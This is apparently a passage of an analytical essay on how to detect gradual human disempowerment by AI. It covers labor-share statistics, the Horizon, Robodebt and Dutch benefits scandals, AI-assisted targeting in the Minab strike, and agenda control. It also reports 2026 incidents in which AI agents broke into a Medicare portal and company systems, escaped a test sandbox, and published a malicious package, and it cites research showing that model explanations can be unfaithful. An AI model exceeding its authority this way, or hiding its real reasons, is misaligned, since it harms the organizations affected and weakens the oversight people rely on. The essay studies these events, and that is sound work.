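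None of these steps is automatic. The dentist lost no influence when part of her salary became profit, and workers who owned large stakes in the companies replacing them would keep much of their income. A government can also tax profits and give the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that citizens who live on such payments have nothing to withhold if the government decides to cut them. Their protection would have to come from votes. This can work, since retired people influence governments without earning wages, but the labor share does not measure whether elections still control what a government does.

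Workers' share of income has risen from below half before, which gives some grounds for optimism. Employees received 49.5 percent of gross domestic income in 1929, slightly less than in the latest quarter, and 58.4 percent by 1970. But employers in the 1930s and 1940s still needed people to do the work, and advanced AI might remove that need.

The labor share can also rise when workers are losing their jobs. In 2020, when the pandemic put millions of Americans out of work, employees' share rose from 53.3 to 54.6 percent, because in a recession other income usually falls faster than pay. Bernstein points out that the share can also rise because the best-paid workers are pulling ahead. The enormous salaries of a few hundred AI researchers count as labor income, just as the benefits officers' pay does.

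Workers can also lose bargaining power for reasons unrelated to AI. The American Prospect reports that private-sector union membership has fallen from 35 to 6 percent of workers since the late 1940s. Popular Information reports that the federal labor board oversaw 30 percent fewer union elections in 2025 than in 2024, and blames the Trump administration's weakening of the board.

### Has the number moved anyone?

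The press reported record lows in workers' share of income throughout 2026. Fortune (2026) reported a low of 53.8 percent in January, and Talking Points Memo's *U.S. Workers Are Getting Record-Low Compensation Based on Their Productivity* reported one of 54.1 percent in March. The higher March figure could be a record low only if the earlier figures had changed, so the bureau had presumably revised them. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* reported another record low in the middle of the year.

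Fortune attributed its January record to automation, but most of those who used the number politically blamed someone or something else. Talking Points Memo pointed to President Trump's policies on immigration, corporate tax and unions. Common Dreams reported that in August Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive campaign group, used a third measure, 54.7 percent of national income, against him. GDN Online attributed the long decline to weaker unions and globalization. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, cited the record in a November speech about inequality. Pope Leo XIV made the clearest link to AI, in an encyclical where he raised concerns about AI displacing workers. Bernstein quotes his warning there that "income from capital risks replacing income from labor".

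News sites began citing the "below half" threshold in early December. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) said 2026 could be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. International Business Times wrongly wrote that it would be the first since records began in 1929, when the share was also below half. A low share meant something different in 1929, because many more people worked for themselves, often on farms, and their earnings did not count as employee compensation.

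Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) gave the most dramatic version. Its headline omitted that the figure excludes the self-employed. The article also quoted an observer who hinted that labor does not get the largest share of the economy, but in DiSalvo and York's breakdown, employees get about three times as much as after-tax profits, interest and rent combined. The site tagged the story with both artificial intelligence and Trump's tax law, so a reader could take the figure as evidence against either.

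A 50 percent threshold turns the slow decline in workers' share of income into a yes-or-no fact, like whether a lake froze. That probably helps people notice the decline, but nothing in the economy changes at 50 percent. By the bureau's measure, the share has not fallen below that level.

It is unknown whether the number has changed anyone's mind. Popular Information connects it with a July Pew Research Center survey in which 76 percent of Americans rated the economy poor or only fair, but the survey cannot show that people had heard of the labor share. Prices were also rising faster than wages around that time, which people notice when they go shopping.

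### How good a sign is it?

The labor share is a better recurring measure than any rate of delegation to AI. Statisticians publish it every quarter, and the annual record begins long before anyone could have delegated a decision to AI. Revisions to past figures complicate comparisons, but analysts can handle this by taking all their data from a single release.

The fall in workers' share of income can't yet be attributed to AI, because no economist can simulate the American economy without AI. Looking for a fingerprint of AI in the data might be more practical. The fingerprint would be a fall that was largest in the industries where AI can do the work, and that began only after firms there adopted it. The decline that Garga and Olivei studied was spread across many industries, which makes AI's effect harder to distinguish from that of older causes.

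Validity is a deeper problem than attribution. Even if economists showed that AI had lowered the labor share by three percentage points, they would have measured only a shift in income. They would still have to find out whether the people who lost income had also lost influence, or had kept it by voting or owning stock.

"Less than half" is easy to understand, so the number is more visible than most statistics. But people have to be told about it, because a payslip shows a wage and not workers' share of the economy. The number also doesn't identify anyone who has suffered harm. If a typist loses her job to AI, her lost wages contribute to the fall to 49.6 percent, but so do tariff revenue, oil prices and dentists' tax planning, and no one could separate her loss from the rest.

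## Can institutional decisions that nobody can explain serve as evidence?

A falling labor share doesn't identify particular victims, but when an institution wrongly accuses someone of theft, or takes away her benefits without being able to explain why, she can tell her own story. Such stories have already moved the public in Britain, Australia and the Netherlands, though none of the three cases involved advanced AI. Ordinary accounting software caused the harm in Britain, a crude averaging formula in Australia, and harsh rules and a simple risk-scoring algorithm in the Netherlands. The cases are evidence of what people notice and how long they take to notice it, but they provide little evidence about AI.

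### Three scandals without advanced AI

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed shopkeepers called subpostmasters ran most of the branches. Bugs in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and the subpostmasters' contracts required them to make up the difference. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed the helpline's instructions. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had the problem. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and the courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Few subpostmasters could produce any, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the data.

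The Australian scheme, known as Robodebt, looked for welfare recipients who had earned more than they reported. Benefits depended on each fortnight's income, but the tax office's records covered a whole year, so the system often divided the yearly figure by 26. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported earning nothing. The system would calculate a debt, and she would have to disprove it, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

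The Dutch tax authority could make parents repay a whole year's childcare benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. From 2013 it also used an algorithm to choose applications for closer inspection, and a foreign nationality could raise the risk score. The officials who inspected those applications did not learn why the scores were so high.

| | People harmed | Harm began | First public exposure | Official finding |
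|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | More than 900 convicted, and thousands more who paid for false shortfalls | 1999 | 2009, by the magazine *Computer Weekly* | 2019, by the High Court |
| Robodebt | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | 2015 | Late 2016, by recipients and journalists | 2019, when the government conceded a court case |
| Dutch childcare benefits | More than 40,000 parents recognized as victims | Mid-2000s | 2017, by the National Ombudsman | 2020, by a parliamentary inquiry |

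Robodebt became visible soonest because it harmed so many people at once. After the government automated the checks in 2016, the number of letters rose from about 20,000 a year to about 20,000 a week, and recipients compared them online under the hashtag #NotMyDebt. Horizon's victims were spread over many years and hundreds of towns, and each thought they were the only one. A slow handover of decisions to AI would probably look more like Horizon.

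The Dutch scandal also produced a memorable image. When parents asked for their files in 2019, the tax authority sent many of them almost completely blacked-out pages. Anyone who saw a photograph of one could tell that the state was refusing to explain itself. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later.

### Why a television drama moved Parliament

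By the end of 2023, journalists had been reporting on Horizon for 14 years. In 2019, in a case brought by 555 subpostmasters, a High Court judge had found that bugs in the software could cause false shortfalls. A public inquiry was questioning witnesses. But the courts had overturned only 93 convictions. Each person had to appeal separately, and many could not face going to court again.

Then ITV, a British television network, showed the four-part drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* from January 1 to 4, 2024. More than nine million people watched the first episode. Over a million signed a petition to strip Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, of a royal honor, and on January 9 she said she would give it back. The next day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced a law to clear the subpostmasters. It took effect on May 24 and quashed convictions in England, Wales and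 Northern Ireland all at once, although Parliament normally leaves individual verdicts to the courts. Scotland passed its own law soon afterwards.

Nobody can know what would have happened without the drama. In December 2023, the board advising the government on compensation had already recommended overturning all the convictions, and an election was due within about a year. The drama probably brought forward a decision ministers were already considering. Still, a week of television achieved more than years of careful journalism, and several circumstances help to explain why.

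The High Court had already found that Horizon was faulty, so the drama didn't have to prove it, and viewers who looked up the story found a judgment that confirmed it. The film of the starving polar bear had no similar confirmation, because nobody had examined the bear.

The drama also showed viewers a pattern that the victims could not see at the time. A subpostmaster alone with her accounts in 2003 had no way of knowing about the other victims. Viewers met several of them in one evening and watched the helpline give each of them the same false assurance. Afterwards, dozens more people contacted lawyers, so the drama helped reveal how many victims there were.

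Finally, Parliament had an obvious and fairly easy remedy. Clearing several hundred shopkeepers required no sacrifice from most voters, and no party wanted to defend the convictions. Politicians have no comparable remedy when a flood raises concern about the climate, because cutting emissions takes decades and affects nearly everyone.

Gradual disempowerment would lack most of these advantages. Viewers were angry with Vennells, Fujitsu and the ministers who had ignored the subpostmasters. In the imagined benefits office, every manager could defend what she did, so a dramatist would struggle to find a villain. The remedy for Horizon was also narrow, because the law cleared the victims but left in place the presumption that computers work properly. The government did not ask for evidence on whether to change that presumption until January 2025.

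### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, 15 of whom were six years old, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). People have blamed AI for the decision behind the strike, but how far AI was responsible is unsettled.

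The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base. By the time of the war, walls separated it from the base, and satellite images showed a playground. Some American analysts had noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still listed the site as military, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) cites sources who told CNN that officials had also ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

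AI was involved through the Maven Smart System, a military platform from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes what people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. They said Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack that day, and that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, trusted its recommendations too much. Preparing a list of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

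Accounts differ on Claude's role in the US strikes on Iran. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude was built into Maven, a system that suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing targets.

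Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike. Both statements could be true even if staff barely reviewed Maven's list before approving it.

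The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings. According to Egypt Independent, investigators had submitted them to Central Command by April, and an official said the delay was due to a need to examine failures going back years. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported Congress's demand for the findings in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Bloomberg later reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November midterm elections. The Pentagon had still not published the findings by November 26, more than three weeks after the vote.

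Outsiders have established much of what is known. Journalists used satellite images and videos to show that a precision weapon had hit the school and to identify the type of missile, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The conflict research group Airwars recorded the names and ages of the dead, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. The White House rejected their report. None of this evidence can show how long an officer looked at Maven's recommendation, or whether she would have caught the error on a list that a colleague had written.

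### Would the school have been hit without AI?

Militaries made such mistakes long before they had AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA blamed databases that had never recorded the embassy's move. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. O'Connor notes that investigators attributed the error to overwhelmed personnel. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, points to a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, and argues that the problem in Minab was not whether AI was involved. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports much the same view from former military officials.

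These precedents show that the strike could have happened without AI, but not whether AI changed the risk. To estimate that change, an attribution study would compare how often strikes were mistaken with and without AI. But Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in the magazine Foreign Policy In Focus. This war therefore offers almost no strikes without AI for comparison, and earlier wars differed in many other ways.

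Even a good comparison could support opposite headlines. Suppose a military without AI strikes 1,000 sites and mistakes a civilian building for a military one four times. With AI, it strikes 10,000 sites and makes the mistake 20 times. AI has halved the risk per strike, from 0.4% to 0.2%, but five times as many civilian buildings have been hit. A general who called the system safer and people near the targets who said it had made their lives more dangerous would both be telling the truth.

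Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that mistaken strikes often come from assumptions nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing procedures can make such errors faster. The Decoder reports that some experts are more hopeful and want more AI to catch notes like the one the military missed. People could therefore cite Minab as a reason to give AI more of the work.

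If Bloomberg's sources are right, the strike resembles gradual disempowerment in that officials cut the staff who might have checked the site, and other people trusted a list because a capable system had produced it. But the officials chose to make those cuts, and commanders could have insisted on a slower review, so the case is better evidence of careless supervision than of an institution that people could no longer control.

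### How a choice can be explained and still not be free

People can lose control of an institution even if they can explain every decision it makes. In their formal model, Moon and Boudreaux, the RAND researchers who measure influence by which coalitions can settle an outcome, describe three ways for people to lose influence. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions, as when the benefits office does not replace officers who retire. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain the power to make decisions, as when they took seats on the five-member panel. In agenda control, AI systems choose the options, as when the office's system wrote all three versions of the rules for the minister.

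If the single minimal coalition that decides everything at the end of the model has only one member, that member is what social choice theorists call a dictator. But a minimal coalition can also be large. A human committee that acts only by unanimous vote has just one minimal coalition, which consists of all its members. A researcher therefore also has to look at who belongs to the coalition to tell this committee apart from a group of AI systems that decide everything.

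Agenda control is the hardest of the three to see. Suppose three officials choose eligibility rules for benefits by majority vote. The possible rules are generous, moderate and strict, and the officials rank them as follows:

- **Amira:** generous, moderate, strict
- **Ben:** moderate, strict, generous
- **Chloe:** strict, generous, moderate

An AI system prepares the meeting and puts forward two of the three rules, with an accurate summary of each.

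| Rules on the agenda | How the officials vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generous and moderate | Amira and Chloe prefer generous | Generous, 2 to 1 |
| Moderate and strict | Amira and Ben prefer moderate | Moderate, 2 to 1 |
| Strict and generous | Ben and Chloe prefer strict | Strict, 2 to 1 |

The system has no vote, but it can bring about any of the three results. A journalist who read the minutes would find that three people voted honestly and could each give a sensible reason. Counting coalitions would show that people held all the power, because any two of them could outvote the third. The only trace of the system's influence is a rule that nobody discussed.

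With these preferences, a majority would prefer another rule to whichever one won, so it's hard to say which result the system prevented. The loss is clearer if all three officials like the generous rule best. If that rule never reached them, they would still adopt one of the others and would have no reason to complain.

To test whether an AI system's list of options is determining officials' decisions, an auditor could ask a separate group to draft options for the same decisions before seeing the list. If the officials regularly preferred an option that the system had omitted, the auditor would have evidence that it was. RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments and companies could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. The results of such an audit would be useful to a minister but hard to dramatize for the public.

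### Counting what nobody can explain

Scandals come to light irregularly, so a regular sign would require a count of unexplained decisions. European data protection law may offer a starting point, because it entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain decisions made solely by automated means. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled that this requires an understandable account of how the system used a person's data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. A regulator could count how often institutions fail to give such an account.

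The count would miss many cases, because an institution can argue that a decision wasn't solely automated if an officer signed it. The court narrowed this gap in 2023 by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. At the benefits office, the claimant's right to an explanation might still depend on whether she could prove that the officer had signed the refusal without reading it.

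AI complicates this count further because it is good at writing explanations. The system in the benefits office took over appeals partly because it gave clearer reasons than the staff did, but those reasons may not be the real ones. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. An office could therefore give a clear explanation for every refusal while its staff understood fewer of the refusals each year.

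Public registers of algorithms are another source of evidence. The Netherlands opened a national one in December 2022, after the benefits scandal, and Britain made entries compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. That November, the Guardian reported that no department had added an entry since the requirement began. Even a complete register would list systems rather than unexplained decisions. Horizon, for example, would have been listed as accounting software, and nothing in the entry would have alarmed a reader.

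Appeals look more promising, because a reversal is an official admission that a decision was wrong. In 2023, Americans appealed 11.7 percent of private Medicare insurers' denials of advance approval, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 81.7 percent of the denials they appealed, according to the health research group KFF. But people who appeal are not a random sample, so nobody knows how many of the other denials were wrong.

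The share of appeals that succeed can be very different from the share of all refusals that were wrong. Suppose the benefits office refuses 10,000 claims, 500 people appeal and 400 of them win, a reversal rate of 80 percent. If every claimant with a good case appealed, only 400 of the 10,000 refusals were wrong, or 4 percent. If every refusal that nobody appealed was also wrong, the total is 9,900, or 99 percent.

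The families of two patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that its algorithm for predicting how long patients needed care had an error rate of 90 percent. They based that figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. But they also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, so the reversal rate is a poor guide to the denials that weren't appealed. UnitedHealth replied that it did not use the tool to decide coverage.

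Institutions can also keep reversals out of public view. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Australian tribunal that heard first appeals on welfare, ruled in several cases that Robodebt's averaging could not establish a debt. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government did not challenge his rulings, and the scheme kept using the method until late 2019. Appeals at the imagined office would reveal even less if the system decided them too, because a low reversal rate would show only that its appeal decisions matched its original ones.

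A random sample would avoid much of this. Each year an auditor could pick 200 refusals, whether or not anyone had appealed, and ask an employee to explain them without using the system. To make sure the employee was not just repeating a written reason, the auditor could change one fact and ask, for example, whether the office would have paid the claimant if she had worked two hours less each week. The auditor would then check the answers against the eligibility rules and the system's result. A headline such as "Staff could explain only 30 of 200 refusals" would be easy to understand, and each of the 170 unexplained refusals would concern a real person.

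### Were bureaucracies any clearer before AI?

Offices were sending people baffling letters before they had computers, so unexplained decisions are not proof that AI is disempowering people. The sociologist Max Weber observed a century ago that bureaucracies protect their power by keeping their knowledge secret. A clerk may refuse a claim because she is tired or dislikes the claimant's name, then invent a respectable reason. Officials have also long controlled which issues and options reach ministers.

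This objection defeats any argument that attributes a decision to AI only because nobody can explain it. The auditor can partly answer it by giving staff the same test on refusals that people decided before the office adopted the system. If staff could explain 150 of 200 old refusals but only 30 of 200 new ones, the office would have become harder for its own employees to understand. She would still have to check whether the rules had also become more complicated, since that would make refusals harder to explain even without AI.

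In all three scandals, people who had worked on the inside reported problems. In 2015 Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, told the BBC that the company could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, warned in an internal memo that the authority had acted unlawfully. The same year, Colleen Taylor, who worked on debts at the Australian welfare agency, complained to her superiors about Robodebt. Their superiors could ignore them, but later inquiries could use what they had said. An office that had handed nearly all its work to AI would have fewer such witnesses, so harm could stay hidden even longer than it did with Horizon, which took ten years to reach the press.

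### Strong on harm, weak on cause

These cases show identifiable harm far more clearly than any measure of delegation or income does. Jo Hamilton could describe what the Post Office did to her, and researchers have listed the children of Minab by name. The cases also become highly visible once somebody exposes them, although exposure took a decade or more in Britain and the Netherlands.

Attribution is weaker. It took a long court case to show that Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and Horizon was ordinary software that experts could examine. For Minab, the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harm linked to AI, describes the targeting system as "purportedly" AI-enabled. That caution is justified while the Pentagon's findings stay secret. If activists make the strike, which killed children, a symbol of lost human control and the Pentagon turns out to have traced it to an old database,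 they will have repeated the mistake made with the starving bear.

The biggest problem with using unexplained decisions as evidence is that they don't reliably track disempowerment. The scandals happened while people were firmly in charge of the institutions that caused them, and people could lose most of their influence through agenda control without a single unexplained decision. A better AI system would also make fewer crude errors than Robodebt did. The public might therefore see the most scandals early on, when institutions used AI badly, and fewer as institutions came to depend on it.

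Scandals do not occur regularly enough to show a trend, because their number depends on journalists, lawyers and luck. The auditor's yearly sample of decisions would show one, but only if offices agreed to the sampling while they still employed people who could explain why an application was refused.

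## Are AI agents that break their instructions the equivalent of extreme weather?

A break-in by an AI agent happens at a specific time, while an unexplained refusal can stay hidden for years. In 2026, AI companies disclosed more than twenty cases in which an AI agent did something nobody had authorized. Like storms, these incidents were sudden and made the news around the world. But people notice a storm when it hits them, and hardly anyone noticed what the agents were doing at the time.

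### Three cases and who discovered them

OpenAI researchers asked one of the company's AI agents to look into medical spending, and early on June 19, 2026, it broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the following months from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of old agent runs. On September 10, the team emailed the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff began looking into the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived.

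The agent had retrieved public and non-public files. Coker reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) that when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on September 24, investigators had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

Anthropic began searching its own records after July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the systems of three real organizations during hacking exercises. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it access. At one company it reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another case it published a malicious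 software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the package registry's automatic defenses removed it. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth intrusion, from January, which its first search had missed.

The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. In July, Anthropic had it invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page had a form that the Philadelphia police use to collect information about unsolved murders, and Claude filled it in as if it might know something about a case. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who later found it in the website's records, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

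| Incident | Who discovered it | Delay before those affected heard | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, from old records | 83 days | Non-public files copied, no known loss of personal data |
| Claude's four intrusions | Anthropic, from old records | More than six months for the oldest | Company data and passwords exposed |
| False murder tip | Anthropic | 81 days | None known |

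The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. Ax Sharma, a security researcher quoted by Coker, thinks other organizations should assume they can't see their own agents doing such things either, unless they monitor the agents while they run.

AI certainly played a part in the incidents in which agents broke their instructions, but it is hard to name a person who suffered from them. The strike on the school in Minab, where AI's part is uncertain, killed children whose names are known.

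### Were they focusing events?

*After Disaster* (1997), by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, examines how disasters change what governments work on. Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or shows that greater harm to it is possible. The public and officials also learn of the event at almost the same time, so officials have little chance to play it down first. One of his cases is the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed a law the year after the spill.

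The Medicare breach meets most of this definition. It was sudden and the first of its kind in Australia, and it suggested that an agent might one day enter a more sensitive system. But the public learned of it last, after OpenAI had known for at least six weeks and the agency for almost two weeks. Information Age describes emails in which government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. The announcement was therefore the event that focused attention, and OpenAI and the government could influence its timing.

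The Hugging Face incident shows the same delay. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the incident for Australian organizations. When it did, nobody in the government knew that an OpenAI agent had been inside the Medicare portal five weeks earlier.

Incidents like these are also becoming less rare. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reported the first disclosures under a new OpenAI policy. A month later the total had reached 19. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) covered the latest, two of which the company rated critical. If the disclosures continue, readers may get used to them, as Americans on Twitter got used to strange weather.

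### What governments and companies did next

Australia reacted quickly. Albanese ordered an urgent review when he announced the breach, and on October 6 a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as Pearlman reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). On November 10 the government announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for not reporting incidents quickly, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator* (2026). It also accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including a suggestion to make it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its AI model from doing harm. Albanese took these steps although he considered the direct effects of the breach minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*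 (2026).

Albanese's government was already developing legislation on AI standards before the breach, which gave it another argument for the legislation. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported in September that laws starting in 2027 might require companies to report breaches. This requirement is the part of the response most likely to have resulted from the breach, because OpenAI's slowness was one of Albanese's main complaints.

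The commitments are also weaker than they sound. *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting and to "explore" ways of supporting it. A government can accept such recommendations without promising to pass a law. The department thought the breach mattered more for what it revealed about the country's preparations than for the damage it did, and called it a "galvanising opportunity".

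OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and called the breach a new kind of cyber incident. It had also interrupted its own work twice. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on August 18 the company had announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now trains such models without live internet access.

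US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but it had not become law by early December. Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which safety advocates considered weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

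A pause in development might slow gradual disempowerment too, but the other measures would have changed little at the imagined benefits office. Australia's proposed standards would require companies to report behavior that conflicts with their intentions. The system in the office did what its managers wanted, so the standards would not have required a report.

### Did the news change anyone's mind?

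AP-NORC's poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published on October 8, 2026, found that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. In September, 73 percent told the pollster Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, as Our World in Data reports in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). Both polls followed weeks of news about rogue agents, but these figures don't show whether opinion changed, so they can't show that the news had an effect.

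For years, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans, in the same words, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and was still about half in 2025. This rise followed the launch of ChatGPT and came before any of the incidents of 2026. Someone who compared a poll from late 2026 with one from 2022 could easily attribute the rise to the agents, even though it happened three years earlier.

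An accident can change public opinion without killing anyone. In 1977, 69 percent of Americans told CBS News and the *New York Times* that they approved of building more nuclear power plants. In April 1979, just after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, 46 percent approved. The polls were almost two years apart, so the accident may not explain the whole fall. The accident also frightened people in a way the Medicare breach could not. More than 100,000 people left their homes, and for days nobody knew how bad the accident would get.

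Experiments suggest that news of one AI failure can damage the reputation of other AI systems. In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Chiara Longoni and colleagues ran 13 studies in which a total of 3,724 participants read about a mistake made by either an algorithm or a human official in government. Participants were more likely to expect other algorithms to fail after reading about an algorithm's mistake than to expect other officials to fail after reading about an official's. They seemed to see algorithms as more alike than people. This suggests that the public could treat a single incident as evidence of a larger problem, but also that people may blame a reliable system for the faults of a different one.

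### Do warning shots lead to action?

AI researchers call an accident a warning shot if it is alarming enough to prompt action but small enough to recover from. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that such accidents would help much. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he noted that COVID-19 killed millions of people, but governments did not then agree to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous. If they couldn't agree on that, he argued, they were unlikely to manage the harder task of restricting AI.

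Birkland found that earthquakes led to more activity in Congress than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers were organized and had proposals ready. Australia's response fits this explanation, since its government was already preparing a law when the breach became public. It also counts against the strongest version of Soares's view, because a small incident was enough to produce a plan for a regulator. But the plan deals mainly with the failure that had just occurred. COVID-19 likewise led governments to buy vaccines and masks much more readily than to restrict research.

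Fixing a failure also prevents the next warning of the same kind. If OpenAI's most capable models have no internet access during training, they can't break into a foreign government's portal during that time, and newspapers won't have such a break-in to report. This is good for security, but Christiano feared this effect when he wrote that people who handle small failures well may never get a medium-sized one.

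### What an obedient system would never do

The incidents show that AI agents sometimes exceed their authority. In July, Anthropic blamed its models' intrusions mainly on how the tests were set up. After a closer investigation, it concluded in September that the models had also behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing. It found no sign that they had pursued goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what they did. The agent in the Medicare portal was likewise looking for information OpenAI's researchers had asked for. So these cases are evidence that AI agents can be dangerously persistent, but poor evidence that they seek power.

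Gradual disempowerment can happen without either fault. A heatwave is a good sign of climate change because it is part of the same process as the slow rise in average temperature. But breaking into a portal is not an extreme version of what the obedient system did at the benefits office.

Disempowerment could even increase as AI agents break their instructions less often. A manager who has read about rogue agents may keep three officers to check the system's work. If engineers make the next version more reliable and the incidents stop, she has less reason to keep the officers and may let them all go.

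Vivid incidents could therefore draw attention to the wrong danger. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* covered the Hugging Face incident and took the phrase in its headline from Geoff Webb, an AI researcher at Monash University, who was imagining the same systems in the hands of a "malicious actor". That fear is reasonable, but it leads to better security and stricter testing, and gives nobody a reason to ask who now decides benefit claims.

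The best evidence against this worry comes from a related dispute over whether talk of human extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. People may be able to worry about more risks at once than critics of extinction talk assumed. The experiments did not test what legislators would do, and legislators can take on fewer issues because a parliament can pass only so many laws in a year.

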